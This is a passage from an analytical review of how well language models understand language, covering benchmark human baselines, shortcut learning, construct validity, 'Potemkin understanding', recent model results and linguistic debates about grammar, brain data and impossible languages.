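The headlines were less careful. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that the system had faced more than 100,000 questions, but most of these were training material. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, welcomed the milestone where "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, checked CNN's claim that computers were getting better than humans at reading and concluded that they weren't. It quoted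 the test's creator, who said that elementary school reading exercises are harder.

### Three more tests and their human scores

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing tasks into *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, hoping that only a model with broad knowledge of English would do well on all of them. In some tasks, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is favourable. In others, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if people began to line up for a White House tour at the other end of Pennsylvania Avenue, then people formed a line at the end of Pennsylvania Avenue.

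The human score for GLUE, 87.1, came from Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They gave online workers short instructions and a little practice, then took the majority answer of five workers to each question. They called the score a conservative estimate because the workers had trained on very few examples, while the models had trained on up to hundreds of thousands. By July 2019, a model called XLNet had passed the human score with 88.4.

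Wang and colleagues had also written a set of trickier sentence pairs to diagnose what models get wrong. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the other way round. Six NLP researchers averaged 0.80 on these pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0. When models overtook people on GLUE's main tasks, the best model score on the diagnostic pairs was still about half the researchers' average.

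In 2019, many of the same researchers replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks. In one item, the system is given the statement that a person's body cast a shadow over the grass, and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass had been cut. Humans averaged 89.8, based on some scores from earlier studies and others that the researchers collected from briefly trained online workers. BERT scored about 20 points lower. In January 2021, systems from Microsoft and Google both scored just over 90. Microsoft called this an important milestone toward general AI in its announcement, but added that the model was by no means at a human level of language understanding.

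The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* discusses an item in which a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed. "It" is the tree, but if the last word is "repaired" instead, "it" is the roof. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence of this kind as an example. Levesque and his colleagues chose items whose answers they thought were obvious to people but hard to find from word statistics. In the first formal competition, in 2016, the best program was right 58% of the time. In 2019, a model with extra training on similar items reached about 90%, and in a 2022 paper, some of the challenge's organisers declared it defeated.

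| Test | Human score | Source of the human score | When systems reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.3% (exact match) | One online worker's answers marked against others' | January 2018 |
| GLUE | 87.1 | Majority vote of briefly trained online workers | By July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Earlier studies and briefly trained online workers | January 2021 |
| Winograd schemas | About 92% | People tested online | Roughly, in 2019 (about 90%) |

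None of these baselines measures how well a careful reader would do with time to think. A system that beats one has done better than a particular sample of people working under particular conditions, usually for low pay. That is a real achievement for software, but it is weak evidence for a headline claiming that the system reads better than "you".

### How systems got the answers

The graupel question shows how a system can find an answer without understanding much. It can find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, cross out the items it lists that the question already mentions, and return what is left. This method works equally well on a list of invented words. Most people who answer correctly probably don't know what graupel is either (it is a kind of soft hail), but they know the question is about the weather.

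In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested whether systems relied on this sort of word matching. They added to each SQuAD paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. Jia and Liang added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A leading system then answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell much less, from about 93% to 80%.

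In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a system has to choose the statement that an argument depends on. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. One statement says that grand theft auto is a felony, and the other says that it is not. The argument needs the first, because the car thief's case would be irrelevant if grand theft auto were not a felony.

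BERT's best result on this test was 77%, three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found that when only one of the two statements contained "not", that statement was right 61% of the time. Following this clue gives the wrong answer in the felon example but does better than guessing over the whole test, and BERT could combine it with other clues. BERT still scored up to 71% when it was given the two statements without the argument, so it relied very little on the argument it was supposed to comprehend.

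Niven and Kao then added a second version of every item, with the same statements but the opposite conclusion. If the conclusion is that felons should *not* be allowed to vote, the remark about the car thief fits only if stealing a car is not a felony, so the other statement becomes the right answer. Any clue in the wording of the statements therefore leads to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best score on the new test was 53%, and guessing would give 50%.

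A score near chance shows that the clues a model relied on are no longer there, but a score far below chance can show which rule it is following. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested BERT and three other models trained on the largest inference task in GLUE. They used pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. On most types of misleading pair, the models were right less than 10% of the time.

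The training data explains this mistake. When the second sentence used only words from the first, it followed from the first in 2,158 training examples and did not in 261. A model that always answers "yes" when the words overlap in this way would therefore be right on about nine in ten of these examples. When McCoy and colleagues added misleading pairs to the training data, the models mostly stopped making the mistake. This may show that they could learn the grammar, or only that they had learned to handle these kinds of sentence.

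The Winograd schemas had similar weaknesses. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model trained on enough text can get the "repaired" version right without working out what happened to the house. GLUE included a modified form of the challenge, in which a system could get 65% by always answering "no".

These older studies show that particular models, mostly from 2016 to 2019, passed particular tests with the help of shortcuts. Later models do much better on this kind of question. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a far larger set of Winograd-style questions from which researchers had filtered out many of the word clues. Current models can easily work out who paid the doctor.

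Models still relied on shortcuts after BERT. *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this, the accuracy of o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models, fell by 17.5 percentage points, and some weaker models lost more than 60. These models were otherwise far more capable than the ones Jia and Liang tested, but they had the same weakness that the added sentence about Jeff Dean exposed. Current models answer the kiwi question correctly, but it is now so well known that this proves little.

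### Construct validity

These tests lacked what psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from personality tests and similar tests, where nobody can check the result against a direct measurement.

Researchers can assess a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematical reasoning, which has several benchmarks. If they all measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also be less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities than to each other (discriminant validity). A maths test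 that ranks models exactly as a vocabulary test does may not be measuring maths.

SQuAD has some validity by these standards. It defines reading comprehension as the ability to read text and answer questions about it, and its task is a fair sample of one part of that ability. But the answer always appears word for word in the paragraph, and when Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions, only 13.6% required combining information from more than one sentence. SQuAD also doesn't test whether a reader notices what a writer implies or why a character is lying, which are part of comprehension too. Its exact match score also measures whether a reader selects the same words as other people, which is separate from comprehension.

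SQuAD also does badly on convergence. People who can find an answer in a paragraph can usually also tell when the paragraph doesn't contain one. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added over 50,000 questions with no answer in the text, and a strong system's F1 fell from 86% on the old version to 66% on the new one. The 2018 scores were therefore good evidence that a system could find the phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question, but weak evidence that it could read in any wider sense.

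People often claim more from a test than it shows. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About a third included a human baseline.

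Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues later varied, to be a generally valid test of school maths. But they caution that people stretch its results to "logical reasoning", and that models' training data probably included some of the questions, since models do worse on new questions of the same kind.

A test can also underestimate a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is expressed on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording, and a model may fail it because it can't produce the required answer format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons between people and models are also often uneven,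 when people get instructions and practice questions and the model gets neither.

### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Even a well-made exam may be valid for people but not for machines. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. An exam asks only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject, which works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get nearly every question about haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

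Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every valid use of the concept and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for any *f* in *F*ₕ,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

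A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ, and then the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, and then says no when asked whether the word rhymes.

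To measure how common this is, the study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The initial test of understanding was to define each concept, which the models did correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

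The 0.55 for classification means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the numbers, and halves the rates for all three tasks. That goes too far, because Mancoridis and colleagues mention the doubling only for tasks with a 50% chance of guessing right, and classification is the only one of the three. The rates for writing and editing are probably the actual error rates.

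The post's other criticisms are better. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so reciting one is doubtful evidence of understanding even in people. The framework needs keystones that guarantee human understanding, and Mancoridis and colleagues don't show that theirs do. They partly address this by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, and report that the models did only modestly better on further questions. The larger omission is that they didn't test any people. Instead they argue, with some convincing examples, that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Some of their test material is also disputable. For psychological biases, experts decided which bias was shown in each post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and sensible people could easily disagree about those decisions.

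Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or non-example of a concept and later judge what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason step by step, did so less than 2% of the time. This test doesn't need a human baseline, because a model that rejects its own example has made a mistake in either writing or judging it. The low rate for o3-mini also suggests that the problem isn't inherent to language models.

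More recent models show a similar gap on grid puzzles. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the standard puzzles. Each model then had to write the rule as a program, recognize valid examples, create one, repair a faulty one and work backwards from output to input. The models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of 50 newly written puzzles.

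Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues allow for this, and show that five different tests of a rule expose more failures than the same test repeated five times. They also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only about a fifth of the time. Frequent disagreement is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct rule. But the result does show that the models were often not using the rule they had written down, as a person might state a rule of grammar and break it in the next sentence. Again there is no proper human baseline. The puzzles also involve no language beyond the instructions, so the results are evidence about how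 unevenly models grasp a rule and only indirectly about whether they understand English.

### What models could do by late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert questions from many fields. One published question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Phan and colleagues introduced the set in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and reported a best score of 8% on all the questions. The score was low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

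Such scores are impressive, but the usual doubts about benchmarks apply. The questions test specialist knowledge, so a person might be unable to answer one despite understanding every word except the technical terms. When a model uses tools, its score measures the model and the tools together.

Those doubts apply much less to a new proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI also published a version that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the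 conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

A model can't get Lean to accept a proof by noticing which statements contain "not". It also couldn't have memorized the answer, because no answer existed yet. So the proof refutes the claim that language models can only retrieve and recombine what people have already written, unless "recombine" is so broad that it covers what mathematicians do. It also counts heavily against Mitchell and Krakauer's 2022 view that AI systems showed at most limited signs of being able to abstract and to reason about what would follow if things were different. If understanding is a matter of ability, it is hard to see what more a system would have to do to count as understanding some part of mathematics.

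On a model-based account, the proof is strong evidence of understanding but not quite understanding itself. The system might have found it through a vast search guided by patterns, without anything like a mathematician's grasp of why it works. But there are so many possible proofs that the guidance would have to be extremely good, and at some point good guidance about which ideas will work is part of what we mean by understanding a subject. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves asked whether it would still make sense to speak of "shortcuts" if statistical methods ever produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

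The proof doesn't bear on other claims. If understanding requires experience, no proof can supply that experience. Nor does the proof help decide whether a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris. It also doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, whose thesis covers only systems trained solely on text.

The claim that models' abilities are uneven also still holds. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six recent models on tasks taken from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to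 better work by people.

Most people would also fail to meet Epoch's standard, and nobody would infer that they don't understand English. But the kind of failure matters, because a reader who can't tell which of a report's findings are important has, in an ordinary sense, not fully understood it. Epoch's results also show that the long-standing problem of test validity remains. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable.

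### Whether critics move the goalposts

People who think machines can understand language complain that critics keep changing the standard. In their view, people treat a test as a measure of understanding until a machine passes it, then say it never measured understanding and propose a harder one. If this happens every time, no result could ever count as evidence that a machine understands.

The history partly supports the complaint that critics reject tests only after machines pass them. The Winograd schemas were supposed to require common sense that no statistics of text could replace, and confidence in them fell mostly after a model did well. But Jia and Liang published their distracting sentences for SQuAD in 2017, months before models made headlines for their scores on it, and Liang had helped create the test. Niven and Kao identified the clues that made the argument test too easy, removed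 them and showed that the score collapsed. When critics can do that, the test was a poor one whether or not a machine had passed it.

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Melanie Mitchell, describes Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Hans was actually watching for small movements that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Nobody accuses the psychologist who discovered this of unfairly changing the standard for arithmetic. Hans could give the right answers, but only when the questioner knew them and he could see the questioner.

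A critic may also fairly give failures more weight than successes. Suppose, for illustration, that a system that understands would pass a test 95% of the time, and that one without understanding would pass 50% of the time by using shortcuts. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system understands by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so one failure outweighs three passes. But critics sometimes overlook that if a failure is evidence against understanding, a pass must be at least some evidence for it. Someone who cited BERT's mistakes about the doctor and the actor should give later models some credit for getting such sentences right.

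The reason a system fails also matters. Suppose an awkward answer format made even a system that understands fail 40% of the time, while one that doesn't understand failed 50% of the time. A failure would then multiply the odds that the system understands by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is only weak evidence against understanding.

Critics have another legitimate reason to change tests when developers optimize for them. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Once hundreds of teams compete to raise a score, they will find whatever raises it, including methods that have little to do with the ability the test was meant to measure. A test can therefore be decent when it appears and bad three years later. This isn't a reason to dismiss early results altogether, because a model that passes soon after a test appears has benefited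 less from this kind of optimization.

The best way to keep people from changing the criteria after seeing the results is for critics to say in advance what would change their minds, and for developers to say in advance what a failure would show. Epoch's work tasks would suit this purpose because Epoch already applies a standard for them to people. Anyone who cites this year's results as a sign that models don't understand what they read should be prepared to count it in the models' favour if one of them meets that standard next year.

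## How close language models are to human language

Benchmarks mostly record how many answers a model gets right. A high score doesn't show that a model is close to human language, because people make mistakes too. *Language models and psychological sciences* mentions that about 20% of people think 400 is more even than 798. A model that makes this mistake one time in five is more like people than a model that never makes it, though it is worse at arithmetic. A psychologist who wants a model of the human mind may prefer it, while an engineer building an assistant wants the more accurate one.

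A system may be called "human-like" because readers can't tell its text from a person's, because it agrees with people's judgements, for instance about which sentences sound wrong, or because it makes the same errors as people. The term can also mean that the system's internal states resemble human brain activity, or that it learns as children do, from a similar amount of language and in a similar order. Current models do best on output and judgements and worst on learning, so people who care about different criteria can disagree about how close the same model is to human language.

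### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides the ability to use a language into two parts. Formal competence is knowledge of the language's rules and patterns. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't. In "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", they make the verb agree with "dogs", even though "bedroom" is closer to it. They say "a beautiful five days in New York", even though "a days" is ungrammatical. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

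GPT-2 was much better at writing grammatical sentences than at making sense. When researchers gave it the words "The meaning of life is", its continuation was grammatical but made little sense, and included a remark that everything about being with people is tied to "those characteristics".

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or listen to music. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke, can still play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations. So it is a mistake to assume that a fluent system must think well, or that a system that reasons badly must have failed to learn the language. Critics have sometimes made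 the second mistake when a model gives silly advice.

The two abilities seem to develop separately in models too. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* followed a model through its training and measured how well its internal states predicted activity in each half of people's brains. A difference between the two halves emerged between 5 billion and 13 billion training tokens, when the model started to write well-formed prose. The model's scores on school maths and common-sense questions did not follow this pattern.

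Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The conclusion about functional competence is now out of date for the best models, which can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, though their abilities are still uneven. The claim about formal competence drew an immediate objection.

### Asking a model about grammar

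In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. Half of the sentences broke a rule, including this slightly shortened example, which lacks a verb such as "won" after "hired": "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later."

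The models were right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They mostly just answered yes, and the GPT-3 version davinci3 did so 89% of the time. They were also inconsistent. Dentella and colleagues asked each model every question ten times, and on average nearly two of the ten answers differed from the model's usual one. They argued that someone who has learned a rule applies it every time.

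Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. They instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. This is the usual method in the field. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that most studies avoid asking models for explicit judgements because the answers are unreliable and may understate what the models know. On these pairs, the GPT-3 models were right nearly every time, except on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like the one about the trophy. People also did worse than chance on those.

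One pair of sentences is enough to show how much depends on the method:

- Gary perhaps still drives to work.
- Gary still perhaps drives to work.

Dentella and colleagues counted the second as ungrammatical. Imagine a model that gives the first sentence five times the probability of the second, but answers yes when asked whether each is correct. On Dentella's method it gets one answer out of two right, which is no better than chance. On Hu's method it passes, because it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If we want to know whether the model resembles people, its "wrong" answer is only weak evidence against that, because 43% of the people in Dentella's own study accepted the second sentence too.

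The original team, Leivada, Günther and Dentella, rejected this in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024). They point out that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, whatever it is compared with. If probability reflects grammar, they say, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find was right only 58% to 60% of the time, about as often as the models' original answers.

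This reanalysis is weaker than it looks, because a probability cut-off wouldn't separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even for a perfect model of English. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give the example of "Snails died the old", which GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable than the ungrammatical one, because its words are rarer. Comparing two sentences with almost the same words removes this problem.

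Leivada and colleagues have a better point about scoring. Hu and colleagues also repeated the original questions with the exact instruction people saw, to answer C for correct and N for not correct. The yes-bias then disappeared in every model but the oldest, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people by Dentella's own answer key. But Hu and colleagues marked the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C", though it looks more like a continuation of the sentence than an answer. It isn't clear how many of the marks depend on replies like this.

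The most likely explanation is that the GPT-3 models had learned more grammar than they could show in explicit judgements. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes preliminary tests that fit this explanation. When a model has had only pretraining, its probabilities can be used to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it seems unable to judge grammaticality when asked. It can separate grammar from meaning on request after further training, even on a small set of instructions that includes no grammar questions.

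### Comprehension questions and newer models

In 2024 Dentella and others made a similar argument about comprehension, using questions they considered very simple. In one, the reader learns that Cleo kissed Alice, that Mary kissed Alice too, and that "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary", and must then say whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no. People answered correctly about 90% of the time, more often than any of the models.

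Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the same questions to 120 new participants, half of whom could not look back at the statements once they saw the question. That group was right 73% of the time, and the group that could look back was right 85% of the time. GPT-4 did better than the first group but not the second, and the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 did better than both.

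Comparing the models with people who can't reread favors the models, which always have the whole text available, but the result for the reasoning models doesn't depend on that comparison. People did worse on questions about kissing, hugging and greeting, probably because these actions are usually mutual, so if Mary kissed two people, it is natural to suppose that one of them kissed her back. Two of the weakest models, Bard and Gemini, also did worse on these questions, which lowered their scores but made them more like people.

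Rakshit and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier reply to Dentella, also had people check how the original team had marked the models' longer answers. One answer, that Andrew was laughed at by Molly, matched the text exactly, but the original team had marked it wrong. Out of 840 answers, the new judges found 191 that the team had wrongly marked as incorrect and 54 that it had wrongly marked as correct.

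They then asked people to rate seven sentences that Dentella and colleagues had used as examples of models' grammatical failures. On six of the seven, the average person disagreed with the linguists' official verdict. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60. When prompted to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it switched to the official verdict on five of the seven. Seven sentences are very few, but they show that getting grammar right and judging it as people do can conflict, and when they do, it is unfair to criticise a model for not doing both.

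### Who did what to whom

Even if a model's judgements agree with people's, it may not reach them in anything like the way a brain does. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki looked for a difference by scanning 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and those within a set shared most of their words. One set began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details, such as that the cameraman did so begrudgingly. Others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which uses the same words to describe a different event.

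Fodor and colleagues measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each pair of sentences. They did the same with the representations in various computer models, then correlated the similarities in each model with those in the brain. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. A negative correlation means that pairs that are more similar in the brain tend to be less similar in the model. Separately, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

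The table gives results for the 918 pairs within sets, where shared words are little help. The brain figures are for the language network. The transformer row is an average over five models.

| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of who did what | 0.047 | 0.533 |
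| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar, and the models built to track roles matched the brain better. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* also reports that the overall similarity between a model's representations of two sentences did not reflect who did what to whom, though people's judgements of similarity strongly did.

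Language models may still be able to tell the cameraman from the director. The same paper found information about roles in many of the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method's. The model in the last row of the table also relied on GPT-4 to label each word's role. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers encode who did what, but claim that transformers don't combine this with the meanings of the words in the way the brain does.

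That claim may be right, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. All the positive brain correlations in the table are below 0.1. Most of the five transformers were designed to represent a sentence as a single list of numbers, and none was a leading chat model. The sentences were all single clauses in the active voice. Reviewers of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, pointed out that the correlation for one of the graph models could be positive or negative depending on the measure of similarity between graphs.

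People's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity, so by this measure human judgements of meaning are hardly more brain-like than the transformers are. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side while a different group of people read them one at a time in the scanner. If so, a difference in tasks could also explain the transformers' poor match with the brain activity.

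### How much language a child needs

The gap between people and models is much clearer in learning. Popescu-Belis estimates that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 5,000 a day, a child has heard about 9 million words by the age of five, when most children speak their language well. Llama 3.1 405B trained on over a million times as much text. The model in the study of the brain's two halves started writing well-formed prose much earlier in its training, but only after at least 5 billion tokens, hundreds of times what the child has heard.

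Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, add that children go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't, and that models show nothing like this. They also compare the 20 watts that a brain uses with the 70 megawatts that one company needed to run 100,000 AI chips. The energy comparison is not very informative, because a data centre trains models or serves many users at once. The difference in data between models and children is a serious problem for anyone who says that models learn as children do.

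Many linguists think that children can learn language from so little data because they are born with knowledge of what a grammar can be like. Futrell and Mahowald accept that language models need far more data than children, but doubt this explanation. Researchers have tried building grammatical structure into neural networks, and these networks learn somewhat faster but still need far more data than children do.

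Futrell and Mahowald also describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The text fitted two rules equally well: that a verb agrees with its subject, and that it agrees with the nearest noun. The networks were then tested on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the two rules conflict. They preferred "is", as people do, though the training text contained no sentences of this kind. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn the rule people use instead of a simpler-looking one, though this doesn't show that children learn it that way.

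### Impossible languages

Bolhuis and colleagues think a sharper test is whether a model learns "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. Grammar rules in human languages work on phrases, not on counting words. No known language, for example, makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is. Linguists call a language with rules that count words impossible, and Bolhuis and colleagues say children can't acquire one. If a model learns such languages as easily as real ones, it can't do much to help explain why human languages are the way they are.

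In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on English and on several altered versions of it, and reported that every altered version was harder to learn. But as Bolhuis and colleagues explain, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that the hardest version had its words shuffled at random, so it had no structure and wasn't a language. The versions with structure were little or no harder to learn than English, and Bowers thinks any remaining difference could come from their general complexity. Two other groups found that models learn English about as well backwards as forwards.

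The backwards result is less damning than it sounds, because reversing a text keeps the words of each phrase together, in mirror order. A learner that relies on phrases could therefore cope with it. Rules that count words are a much better test. The evidence is that these are somewhat harder for models, though the two sides dispute how much harder.

People might not pass the test either. Both sides cite a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned real rules of Italian and invented impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald note in their response to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), that the adults learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a network including Broca's area, a region important for language, reacted differently to the impossible rules. These findings are compatible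 if adults learn impossible rules as puzzles, using other parts of the brain. But in that case, the difference between possible and impossible languages doesn't appear in how well people learn, which is all that the experiments on models have measured. A fair comparison would need to study how children learn or look inside the models.

### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

In 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by Futrell and Mahowald with 25 commentaries and their response. The article starts with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, and becomes ungrammatical when its words are reversed. In 1957 Chomsky argued that a statistical model could not tell the original from the reversed version, because presumably neither had ever occurred in English. Futrell and Mahowald say that neural networks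 have since learned many of the patterns that linguists thought no statistical learner could learn, such as how a question word relates to a gap later in the sentence.

Futrell and Mahowald think of language models as something to study alongside people, not as a replacement for linguistic theory. This is because a problem as hard as language may have only a few good solutions, so separate systems that solve it may come to resemble each other. They cite a network trained to recognise objects, whose layers turned out to resemble those in the visual system of primates. In their view, a model is close to human language to the extent that it has learned the structures linguists describe. Researchers can check this by testing the model on controlled sentence pairs, and by altering its internal states to see what changes.

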